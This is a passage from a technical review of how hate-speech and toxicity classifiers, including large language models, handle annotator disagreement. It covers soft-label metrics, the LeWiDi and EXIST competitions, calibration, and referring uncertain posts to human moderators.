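Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in nine combinations of model and dataset. Choosing T with majority labels always gave a worse Brier score against the soft labels than choosing it with the soft labels. The size of this difference is more informative than its direction, which is almost guaranteed because choosing T with soft labels optimises the score that Dogah reports. The difference averaged 0.003 for photographs of everyday objects and animals, on which people mostly agree, and 0.079 for textual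 inference. However, Dogah used different examples to choose the two temperatures, so some of the difference may come from the examples.

Neither study includes hateful or offensive language. The mechanism does not depend on the subject, so the bias probably exists for such language too, but its size there is unknown.

Even with soft labels, temperature scaling can't change the order of posts by confidence when there are only two labels. If a classifier is more confident about a 3–2 post than about a unanimous one, it will remain so at any temperature. Scaling can bring probabilities closer to vote shares on average, but it can't make a classifier better at identifying contested posts. Baan and colleagues saw the consequence in RoBERTa. After temperature scaling, its calibration error against the majority fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the vote shares fell only from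 0.26 to 0.22. RoBERTa made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the vote shares almost exactly on fewer items.

### Measuring the distance from the votes

Researchers who compare a model with the soft label need a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Besides the Brier score, a common choice is cross-entropy:

CE = −Σₖ qₖ × log₂ pₖ

As before, q is the soft label and p is the model's prediction. Manhattan distance is simpler and is the sum of the absolute differences, Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|, which is twice the total variation distance. The table shows these measures for the tweet about German tourists, whose soft label is (0.6, 0.4).

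| Model's probabilities (offensive, not offensive) | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Model's entropy minus annotators' entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1.09 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.12 | 0.4 | −0.25 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 2.67 | 0.78 | −0.89 |
| (1, 0) | Infinite | 0.8 | −0.97 |

For a 3–2 vote, cross-entropy is 0.97 bits even when the prediction is perfect, because its minimum is the entropy of the vote. It also penalises extreme confidence far more than Manhattan distance does. Raising the majority label's probability from 0.99 to 1 barely changes the Manhattan distance but makes the cross-entropy infinite, because two people chose the label that now has zero probability. In practice, software replaces the zero with a tiny number. Cross-entropy is also asymmetric. The predictions (0.4, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.2) are equally far from the vote shares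 of (0.6, 0.4), but cross-entropy is slightly lower for the first, which gives the minority label the higher probability.

Manhattan distance favours overconfidence when votes are few. Suppose 60% of people find a post offensive and only one of them labels it. A model that predicts 0.6 will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.96 from that label, while a model that predicts 1 does better, with an average of 0.8. The effect shrinks as panels grow, but with three votes per post the measure still slightly favours a prediction of 1 over 0.8 when 80% of people find the post offensive. With the Brier score and cross-entropy, predicting the true share gets the best score on average, however many people vote.

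On a graded scale, a measure should also reflect the distance between answers. For the earlier ratings of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2 on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive), the soft label is (0.4, 0, 0.6). One model predicts (0, 0.4, 0.6) and another predicts (0, 0, 1). Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.8. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how much probability has to move and how far:

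W = Σⱼ |P(j) − Q(j)|

P(j) and Q(j) are the total probabilities of all answers up to and including j. For the first prediction, 0.4 of the probability has to move one step, so W is 0.4. For the second, 0.4 has to move two steps, so W is 0.8. With a yes-or-no question, the Wasserstein distance is half the Manhattan distance, so it adds no information.

All these measures test whether a model's probabilities match the votes. A weaker test is whether the model is less certain about contested posts. Researchers can calculate the entropy of the votes and of the model's probabilities for each post, then correlate the two across the dataset. Suppose four posts have votes of 5–0, 4–1, 3–2 and 2–3, and the model's confidence is 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The correlation is 0.94, although the model is far too confident about the last two. It would still be 0.94 if the model had predicted the minority's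 label every time, because entropy does not depend on which label has the higher probability.

A correlation also reduces the whole relationship to one number. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) studied 29 models on three datasets and found that annotator disagreement and model confidence are correlated, but that the relationship is neither linear nor consistently in one direction. For instance, a model's uncertainty might rise from unanimous posts to posts with a 4–1 split, then level off. Unlike a correlation, the average confidence at each level of agreement would show this pattern.

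### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The choice of measure affects which models look best. The clearest evidence comes from Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions in which research teams predict annotators' votes on the same data.

The 2023 edition used four datasets: tweets about Brexit and immigration labeled for hate speech, Arabic tweets labeled for misogyny and sexism, abusive messages to chatbots, and MD-Agreement. Thirty teams submitted predictions, and Leonardelli and colleagues ranked the teams by cross-entropy against the soft labels. They also reported an F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms but compares only the predicted label with the majority label.

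On the Arabic tweets, the two teams that tied for the best F1 score, 84.8, came joint 14th on cross-entropy. On the Brexit tweets, one team had the same F1 score as a baseline that labels every tweet "not hateful", but the team's cross-entropy was 0.39 and the baseline's was 2.72. F1, the usual measure, did not reflect that the baseline was certain about every tweet while the team's model evidently was not.

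Leonardelli and colleagues took 14 of the best entries and divided the test items by how far annotators had agreed. The correlation between F1 and cross-entropy was weak on items where the vote was closest and moderate on items with more agreement. On the closest votes, the predicted label was wrong 46% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With so many wrong predictions, the bias in temperature scaling described by Tao and colleagues might be weak on these posts and arise mainly from posts with one dissenter.

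A cross-entropy score should be compared with the lowest score possible on the same dataset, which is higher when annotators disagree more. The best score was 0.47 on MD-Agreement and 0.19 on the chatbot messages, but MD-Agreement's annotators disagreed more, so the difference doesn't show that teams did worse on it. The published scores appear to use natural logarithms. If so, a model that predicted the split of votes on every MD-Agreement item exactly would score about 0.34, and one that always answered 0.5 would score 0.69. The best entries had therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between those two scores.

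The Brexit data also show that measures based on soft labels cannot distinguish disagreement between groups from disagreement within them. Three of the six annotators were Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three were not. Whenever the two groups fully disagreed, the Muslim annotators had found hate speech and the others had not. The soft label for such a tweet is (0.5, 0.5), the same as for a tweet that split the annotators three to three but divided each group internally. A model that predicted 0.5 would get a perfect score on both tweets.

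The 2025 edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), dropped cross-entropy because earlier work had shown that it behaves counterintuitively, and used Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for graded scales instead. A perfect score is now always 0, which is easier to interpret, but the worst possible Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale, so scores on different datasets still aren't comparable. This edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and textual inference, so its findings about how to measure disagreement were not tested directly on hate speech.

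On the irony data, the best entry had a Manhattan distance of 0.42, or about 21 percentage points between the predicted and actual vote shares. Part of that gap is due to chance, since each item had only about five votes. One of the two teams that tied for first place on this dataset had trained its model to minimise Manhattan distance directly. A good score can therefore reflect fitting to the measure as well as how well the model captures disagreement.

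In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) trained five models of annotators' judgements under the same conditions and scored them with several measures on the four 2025 datasets. The rankings changed substantially with the measure, and no model was consistently best across the datasets on any single measure. A claim that one model represents disagreement better than another therefore means little unless we know which measure was used. For toxicity data with three to five votes per post, the Brier score against the soft label is probably the safest default. It favours predicting the true share even when votes are few, and one overconfident prediction can't dominate the average.

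### Soft evaluation of sexism detectors in EXIST

EXIST, an annual competition on detecting sexism in social media, evaluates systems against both majority labels and soft labels. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's edition, in which 114 teams analysed English and Spanish tweets, memes and TikTok videos. The "hard" evaluation compares one predicted label with the majority label and leaves out every item without a clear enough majority, so the most contested items don't affect the result. The "soft" evaluation keeps those items and compares the predicted probabilities with the share of annotators' votes each label received.

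Its official measure is a soft version of the Information Contrast Measure (ICM). ICM weights each label by its information content, which is higher for rarer labels, so a system gains more by correctly identifying a rare kind of sexism than a common one. It also penalizes confusing one kind of sexism with another less than missing the sexism altogether. These priorities are sensible for a detector, but they mean that the score reflects more than the distance between the model's probabilities and people's votes.

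The soft labels for the videos are also coarse. Plaza and colleagues had a pair of students, one man and one woman, label each video, so the share of "sexist" votes can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A model that correctly predicted that 80% of people would call a video sexist could not match the video's soft label.

Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) took part in the 2026 edition of EXIST, which covered memes and short videos. EXIST added recordings of brain activity, heart rate and eye movements from people viewing the material, to capture reactions that a vote leaves out.

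The 2026 results again depend on the measure. On the EXIST (2026) soft leaderboard for identifying sexism in videos, the top system has an ICM score of 0.54 out of a possible 2.85. Its cross-entropy is 1.23, which is worse than the 0.83, 0.78 and 0.84 of the systems in second to fourth place. A system that ignored the videos and gave each one a probability of 0.5 would have a cross-entropy of at most 1, so the winner did worse than that by this measure. The most likely explanation is that the winner made some very confident predictions that the annotators contradicted. A platform whose moderators reviewed only low-confidence videos might well be better off with the second-placed system.

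## Whether trained classifiers are uncertain where annotators disagree

Classifiers are usually slightly less confident on posts that annotators disagree about, but the relationship is weak when the classifiers are trained on majority labels. Training on soft labels strengthens it. This doesn't necessarily make a classifier more useful to moderators, because the posts that annotators disagree about aren't always the ones it misclassifies.

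### Sources of uncertainty

The simplest measure of a classifier's uncertainty is the entropy of its output probabilities. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several copies trained from different starting points, like the five described earlier. Dropout sampling approximates an ensemble with less compute. Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off when training ends. If they leave it on and run a post through the network five times, they might get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.7.

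Ensembles and dropout sampling mainly add an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to a single model's output, whereas annotator disagreement is mostly aleatoric. There is no strong reason to expect either method to detect this disagreement unless the individual copies of the model have already learned something about it.

How much a classifier can learn about annotator disagreement depends on its training labels. Majority labels preserve some information about disagreement. If 60% of people find a certain kind of post offensive and three annotators label each example, the majority label will be "offensive" about 65% of the time. A classifier trained on many such posts could learn to give "offensive" a probability of 0.65. But a large network can also memorise the label of each training post and become certain about it.

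Soft-label training uses the vote shares as the target instead. Label smoothing looks similar, but it moves a fixed amount of probability, often 0.1, from the majority label to the other labels on every post, regardless of how the votes were divided. A third approach gives the classifier a separate output for each annotator, and developers then average the outputs or look at how much they differ.

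### Correlations with annotator entropy

Few studies compare these kinds of uncertainty directly with annotators' votes. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), researchers have mostly used soft labels to train models or score predictions, and have paid less attention to the models' uncertainty.

Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) make the clearest comparison in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They used film reviews labelled for sentiment, online comments labelled for emotion, and 4,674 of the Gab posts described earlier, labelled as hateful or not. They trained three standard language classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) on each dataset and correlated the entropy of the classifiers' probabilities with the entropy of the annotators' votes. The table shows averages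 over the three classifiers.

| Method | Sentiment | Emotion | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| Label smoothing | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.046 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.084 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.212 | 0.218 | 0.073 |
| Soft-label training | 0.290 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Alies and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the best of the methods that use only majority labels. On hate speech, dropout sampling was slightly ahead, but by less than the variation between the three classifiers. Neither method did well, since the ensemble's correlation of 0.073 means that its uncertainty accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in annotator disagreement.

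Small panels partly explain the low correlations. Most of the Gab posts had three votes, so the recorded entropy was nearly always either 0 or 0.92 bits. Suppose half of the posts have a 5% minority in the population and half have a 40% minority. Three annotators would split on 14% of the first group and 72% of the second. Even a model that sorted every post into the correct group would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the recorded entropy. Compared with 0.58, the 0.375 from soft-label training looks respectable. But the ensemble's 0.073 comes from the same posts and votes, so small panels can't explain why it did so much worse.

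Long training may be part of the explanation. Alies and colleagues trained most of their models for 14 passes over the data, and the hate speech training set had only about 3,300 posts. The models seem likely to have memorised the data, which would have erased any trace of disagreement that the majority labels contained.

On hate speech, label smoothing brought the model's probabilities much closer to the vote shares, with a mean squared error of 0.121 compared with 0.179 for the ordinary model and 0.092 for soft-label training. However, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and annotator entropy was only 0.046. Label smoothing made the model less confident on all posts, which reduces the average error when many posts are contested, but it barely helped distinguish the contested posts from the rest.

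To test whether such correlations are useful in practice, Alies and colleagues had each model flag its most uncertain 40% of posts as contested. On hate speech, the ensemble misjudged whether a post was contested 42.9% of the time, and the soft-label model 37.4%. Because 45.9% of the posts counted as contested, flagging none would have given a 45.9% error rate, only slightly worse than the ensemble's.

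Classifiers do better on Civil Comments, where about ten people rated each comment. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) used ROC AUC to measure how well the closeness of a model's score to 0.5 identifies the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Perspective's AUC was 0.75 on a subset of 435 comments. The open-source classifier Detoxify reached 0.77 when trained on Civil Comments and 0.65 when trained on Wikipedia comments. The Wikipedia version is the fairer test because the other two models may have been trained on these comments.

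Yadav also trained a simple logistic regression, which counts words and short phrases, on the majority labels of about 142,000 comments. It scored 0.70 on comments it hadn't seen. A classifier can evidently learn where people disagree from majority labels, at least when it has a lot of data and is too simple to memorise it. Some of this success may come just from detecting that a comment is somewhat rude, which is enough to find a good share of the contested comments because many of the ones people agree about are completely harmless.

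### Three classifiers trained on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain. The first, the classifier discussed earlier, learned from majority labels, and the second learned from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and its prediction was the average of those outputs.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
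|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on contested posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in errors at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

All three classifiers were 22 to 28 percentage points less accurate on contested posts. Part of this gap comes from the labels. HateXplain's test set leaves out posts that received three different labels, so every contested post had a two-to-one vote, and such majorities are unstable for the reasons given earlier. If a share p of people favour the more popular of two labels, a two-to-one vote picks that label with probability p.

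The resulting gap in accuracy between agreed and contested posts depends on how disagreement is spread across the posts. Suppose every post divides the population 79/21. About half of the posts would then be contested, as in HateXplain. A model that always predicted the population's majority would score 98% on the agreed posts and 79% on the contested ones. Now suppose that everyone agrees on a third of the posts and the rest divide people 57/43. About half would again be contested, but the same model would score 90% and 57%. The gap is 19 points in the first case and 33 in the second, even though the model predicts the majority view correctly for every post in both.

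Real classifiers make other mistakes too. If these are equally common on all posts, and common enough to bring accuracy on agreed posts down to 80%, the two gaps shrink to about 12 and 25 points. The majority-trained model's gap of 22 points lies between them. Unstable labels could therefore explain anything from about half of it to all of it. (This is a rough estimate, since HateXplain has three labels and the calculation assumes two.)

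Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the annotation and that better training can't solve it. They suggest replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm. That may well be a good idea, but the accuracy gap is weak evidence for it. When annotators are almost evenly split, the majority label is close to random, and soft labels can't help a model predict it.

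The confidence figures are more informative. Of the 950 contested test posts, 405 were split between "hate" and "offensive", with no votes for "normal". When a model gets such a post wrong, it has predicted a label that at most one of the three annotators chose. Average confidence in these wrong labels was 0.710, which is hard to justify even allowing for how poorly three people represent the population. Soft-label training lowered it to 0.648.

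The per-annotator model's 0.495 looks best, but averaging may explain it. Some of the model's 106 outputs were trained on as few as 50 posts, and averaging outputs of mixed quality would lower confidence whether or not they had captured annotators' real views. The model also did far worse than the others on contested posts with the majority label "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide minority predictions that individual outputs have learned. The figures cover only errors on boundary posts, so they can't show whether any of the three models meets the relaxed requirement of being less confident on boundary posts than on agreed ones.

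### Soft labels in other studies

Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, trained a large version of RoBERTa on HateXplain combined with Measuring Hate Speech and compared its confidence on unanimous and contested posts. With majority labels, its confidence was mostly near the top of the scale for both, though less often for contested posts. With soft labels, more contested posts got middling confidence, but most still got high confidence. Khurana and colleagues suspect that three to five votes per post are too few to learn from.

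Falk and Lapesa found a clearer benefit from soft-label training on a related subject. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (2025) compared it with an ensemble trained on majority labels, using texts that annotators had labelled for moral values such as fairness or loyalty. With soft labels, the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.16 to 0.25 for short arguments, from 0.29 to 0.41 for Reddit posts and from 0.51 to 0.54 for tweets. The ensemble's 0.51 on tweets is far above any of Alies and colleagues' results for majority labels, so their low figures shouldn't be taken as typical of all subjective tasks.

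On average, however, the soft-label model was less certain than the annotators about the Reddit posts, whereas the ensemble had been more certain than they were. Falk and Lapesa found that the soft-label model stayed unsure even when the annotators agreed. For a moderation team, this would mean paying people to review posts that nobody disputes.

In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in models that grade the severity of cyberbullying. Five people rated each of 9,553 Instagram comments, and all five chose the same level (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of them. The models fitted the votes worst on those unanimous comments, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, and best on comments with a 3–2 split, with scores of 0.06 to 0.07. A model would score 0.32 if it gave a probability of 0.6 to the level that all five people chose and 0.4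 to one of the others.

Some of that apparent underconfidence may be justified, since a small panel sometimes agrees by chance on a comment that divides the wider population. In a dataset with so few unanimous comments, many of them could be the result of chance.

The main result of Bisharat and colleagues is about how little soft-label training adds once a model is properly calibrated. They started with a model trained on majority labels and improved it step by step:

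| Step | Brier score against the soft labels |
|---|---|
| Majority-trained model | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling with majority labels | 0.182 |
| A more flexible adjustment with majority labels | 0.164 |
| The same kind of adjustment with soft labels | 0.144 |
| Soft-label training as well as adjustment | 0.137 |
| Best possible score with five votes per comment | 0.069 |

Temperature scaling alone closed half the gap to the best possible score. Retraining on soft labels added only the last 0.007, so a platform that already has a classifier would probably gain little by retraining it. Adjusting the existing classifier worked almost as well with one vote per comment as with five. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, adjusting with soft labels was no better than temperature scaling.

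The two studies measured different things, which is why this result seems to contradict Alies and colleagues' finding that soft-label training made the biggest difference. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from correcting general overconfidence, which the strict version of the test penalises most heavily. A model can improve its score a lot this way without getting any better at ranking comments by how contested they are, and Bisharat and colleagues report that their models' confidence did not track human disagreement.

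Collecting extra votes also corrects wrong majority labels, so a model trained on soft labels may improve because of the corrections rather than the soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects using images of handwritten digits, each labelled by about six people. On images that annotators disagreed about, switching from the corrected majority labels to soft labels cut the KL divergence between one network's predictions and the votes from 1.66 to 0.67. This improvement came from the vote shares, since the majority labels had already been corrected. Ambiguity in handwritten digits is much simpler than ambiguity in language, however, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that the result carries over.

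### Referring uncertain comments to moderators

With abstention, a model decides the cases it is sure about and leaves the rest to people. The standard early study of this for toxicity is *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021). It examines which comments to send to moderators when they can review only a fixed share.

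Platforms commonly sent moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with sending the comments whose scores were closest to 0.5. They trained versions of BERT, including ensembles and versions that used dropout sampling, on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia discussions and on Civil Comments. They assumed that moderators always give the correct label, which they took to be the dataset's label.

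Their main measure of a referral method is review efficiency, the share of referred comments that the model would have got wrong. It determines the accuracy of the whole system:

Combined accuracy = Acc + α × RE

Acc is the model's accuracy on its own, α is the share of comments that moderators review and RE is the review efficiency.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments a day and its model is 92% accurate, about the level of the BERT models on Wikipedia, so it makes 800 mistakes. The moderators have time to review 500 comments, so α is 0.05. If the platform sent them random comments, 8% would be mistakes, the moderators would correct 40 and accuracy would rise to 92.4%. If it sent the most toxic-looking comments, most would be plainly toxic and the model would already be right about them. At an efficiency of 10%, the moderators would correct 50 mistakes and accuracy would rise to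 92.5%. If it sent the most uncertain comments and 40% were mistakes, the moderators would correct 200 and accuracy would rise to 94%.

Kivlichan and colleagues found that referring comments to moderators by uncertainty rather than toxicity raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in some conditions. On Wikipedia comments, changing the referral method improved how well the system ranked comments (its ROC AUC) more than any change of model did. On Civil Comments, where toxic comments were rarer, the efficiency advantage disappeared once moderators reviewed about 2% of the comments.

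They also found that the Brier score was a poor guide to how well a model worked with moderators. Referral depends only on how the model ranks comments, which the Brier score measures only indirectly. A team choosing a model for referral should test how well each model ranks comments, even if the Brier score is the better default for comparing probabilities with vote shares.

These results do not show that the models referred contested comments for review. Kivlichan and colleagues counted mistakes against a single correct label, so their method succeeds if it finds likely errors, whether the comment is in an unfamiliar dialect or readers disagree about it.

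Yadav shows that the two aims can conflict when mistakes carry different penalties. In one scenario, the penalty for leaving a comment up is 5 times the share of people who find it toxic. The penalty for removing it is 1 times the share who don't, and the penalty for reviewing it is always 0.5.

| Share who find it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
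| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | None |
| 17% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | None |

Once the cost of review is counted, reviewing the most contested comment is no better than removing it automatically. Review is most valuable for comments that about one person in six finds toxic. Yadav tested this on Civil Comments with a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities. After the probabilities were calibrated, sending reviewers the comments closest to an even split was slightly worse than sending them comments at random.

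The table depends on Yadav's assumption that removing a contested comment harms only the people who don't find it toxic, and that this harm is small. A platform that thinks contested comments deserve a human decision for their own sake would need a way to find them as well as likely errors. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes training one model to predict both a comment's toxicity and how much annotators would disagree about it, so that moderators get two scores and can tell contested comments from likely errors.

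### Crowd-Calibrator

Khurana and colleagues' method, Crowd-Calibrator, also predicts people's votes separately, but uses the predictions to decide when the classifier should abstain. An ordinary classifier trained on majority labels predicts whether a post is hateful. A second component estimates how a crowd would vote, and if that estimate is far from the classifier's prediction, the classifier doesn't answer.

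Most hate speech datasets have too few votes per post to train the second component directly. Khurana and colleagues therefore found 24 annotators in two other datasets who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. They trained a small network to imitate each annotator and combined the predictions into an estimated vote.

Suppose the classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 0.95 and the estimated vote is 0.55. The distance between them is 0.40, so the classifier abstains. If the classifier's probability is also 0.55, the distance is zero, and a classifier using distance alone would label the post hateful even though both components are uncertain. To prevent this, the best versions of the method add the classifier's entropy to the distance.

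Khurana and colleagues compared this with abstaining when the classifier's confidence is low. They measured average accuracy on the remaining posts as the classifier abstained on more and more posts.

| Test posts | Low confidence | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Davidson and colleagues' tweets | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| A 2018 dataset of abusive tweets | 0.770 | 0.791 |
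| HateCheck, a set of short test cases | 0.570 | 0.726 |

On posts like those in the classifier's training data, Crowd-Calibrator barely improved on plain confidence. At 90% accuracy, the classifier could answer 69.8% of posts with Crowd-Calibrator and 69.3% with plain confidence. Crowd-Calibrator did better than plain confidence on unfamiliar datasets, and by a wide margin on HateCheck. A classifier's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar posts, so adding the output of separately trained networks helps more there.

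The gains on unfamiliar datasets are probably somewhat inflated. The results depended on which annotators the crowd component imitated, and Khurana and colleagues report the set that worked best for each test dataset. A platform facing new material wouldn't know in advance which set would work best. Like Kivlichan and colleagues' measures, the scores also measure how well the classifier avoids errors, and don't show whether the posts it declined were the ones that people disagreed about.

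The method helped more on textual inference, where Khurana and colleagues could train the crowd component on items with 100 votes each. Average accuracy on the same kind of items rose from 0.811 to 0.858. This suggests that the method is limited on hate speech mainly by its estimate of the crowd, which is based on two dozen people.

### When reviewers disagree too

Sending contested posts to a moderator may just replace the model's guess with one person's opinion. Kivlichan and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that moderators are always right. Without that assumption, the formula becomes

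Combined accuracy = Acc + α × (m − (1 − RE))

where m is the share of referred comments that moderators judge correctly. In the example with 500 reviews and an efficiency of 40%, the model was already right about 60% of the referred comments. If moderators are right about 70%, accuracy rises from 92% to only 92.5%. If they are right about 60%, the reviews achieve nothing.

That second case is plausible. When a comment divides people 60/40, a randomly chosen reviewer who goes by personal opinion will side with the majority 60% of the time. A panel of five would do so 68% of the time, but 500 reviews would then cover only 100 comments. The platform would gain eight correct decisions a day.

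In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved automated decisions. Disputes often arose where the user's intent was hard to read, as with trolling. These figures cover every kind of rule, not just rules against abuse, and they presumably miss many cases that a second moderator never looked at but would have decided differently.

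The objection is strongest where reviewers can rely only on their own reactions. Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement, as they did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Moderators can also read the thread and check who is speaking, which may be enough to identify a reclaimed slur. In both cases the reviewer knows something that the original annotators didn't, and m can be much higher than one would estimate from the original votes.

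Where people would still disagree after all that, greater accuracy can't be the reason for a review. A platform might still want one so that somebody is answerable for the decision, or so that several people have a say in it. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that sends a case to a panel if moderators are likely to disagree about it. Its model predicted disagreement in a toxicity dataset by estimating how each of 100 annotators would rate a comment and combining the estimates into a score. It was correct for 73% of comments, compared with 70% for a model without information about individual annotators. At that accuracy, many panels would discuss comments that one moderator could have settled alone.

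## Whether large language models are uncertain where annotators disagree

Large language models tend to be slightly less certain about posts that divide annotators, but their answers vary much less than the annotators' votes. The size of this gap depends on how researchers measure a model's confidence, and some published evidence of overconfidence is weaker than it looks. Models match the votes better when researchers ask them to predict the vote or train them on real votes.

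### Three ways to measure confidence

Suppose a language model answers "yes" when asked whether a post is offensive. Researchers can estimate its confidence in three ways:

- They can ask it to state a percentage, so that it answers "yes, 80%".
- They can ask the question five times and count the answers. Four "yes" answers give a confidence of 0.8.
- They can read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, the confidence in "yes" is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9.

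Each method has drawbacks. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that stated percentages are often too high or bunched at round numbers. Repeated answers take more compute, and five yes-or-no answers can only give a confidence of 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Token probabilities aren't always available, and they can mislead when a model writes out its reasoning first. The final "yes" then mostly repeats the conclusion already reached, so its probability can be close to 1 even if another run would have ended in "no".

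A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can also differ for the same answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just after its answer explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence, beyond what token probabilities could explain, so stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. Studies have reached different conclusions about which of the two is more accurate, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare them.

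All three methods measure the model's confidence in its own answer. Researchers can instead ask the model to estimate the soft label, which is the percentage of annotators who would call the post offensive.

### Early results on implicit hate

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods using Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all first released in 2023. They took 1,200 posts each from Latent Hatred and Social Bias Frames, and 260 from ToxiGen, whose machine-written statements are easier to classify. Half of the posts in each sample were hateful.

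They used ROC AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities did best on all three datasets. Their AUC was only 0.64 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred but 0.89 to 0.96 on ToxiGen. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

| Method | AUC, Latent Hatred | Calibration error, Latent Hatred | AUC, ToxiGen | Calibration error, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
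| Repeated answers | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Stated percentages had the lowest calibration error on Latent Hatred and the highest on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues explain this by showing that each method's confidence stayed in the same narrow range however hard the dataset was. On Latent Hatred, Llama 2's stated confidence was mostly between 0.7 and 0.8, while the other two methods mostly gave more than 0.9. A model that said 75% every time would, by coincidence, have a lower calibration error on a dataset where it was right 65% of the time (0.10) than on one where it was right 92% of the time (0.17).

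The prompts may have caused some of this bunching. They included six example posts with stated confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, which average 73%, so Llama 2 may have copied the examples. Mixtral's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50 on all three datasets, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments test whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, not whether it is less confident when annotators disagree. Model error and annotator disagreement are hard to separate on Latent Hatred, where about half of the crowd's labels came from two-to-one votes, so unstable labels may account for part of the low AUC.

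### GPT-4o on split votes

In 2025, Lu and colleagues tested more directly whether models are uncertain where annotators disagree. They used 12 models, nearly all of them 2024 versions, and the tweets in MD-Agreement, each labeled by five annotators. They asked each model whether each tweet was offensive, yes or no, at five sampling temperatures between 0 and 1, and used the share of "offensive" answers as the model's confidence. They then calculated the squared difference between this share and the share of annotators who voted "offensive". For OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, they measured only accuracy, because it didn't allow the temperature to be changed.

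The first two rows of the table show their results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had the lowest error. The other rows are calculations for comparison.

| | Unanimous | 4–1 | 3–2 | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 94% | 81% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, squared error | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.114 |
| Same accuracy, but five identical answers every time | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.140 |
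| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| Always 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.109 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident on contested tweets. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o scored 60% on tweets with 3–2 votes, but if the population were split 60/40 on those tweets, a model that always gave the more popular answer would also score 60%.

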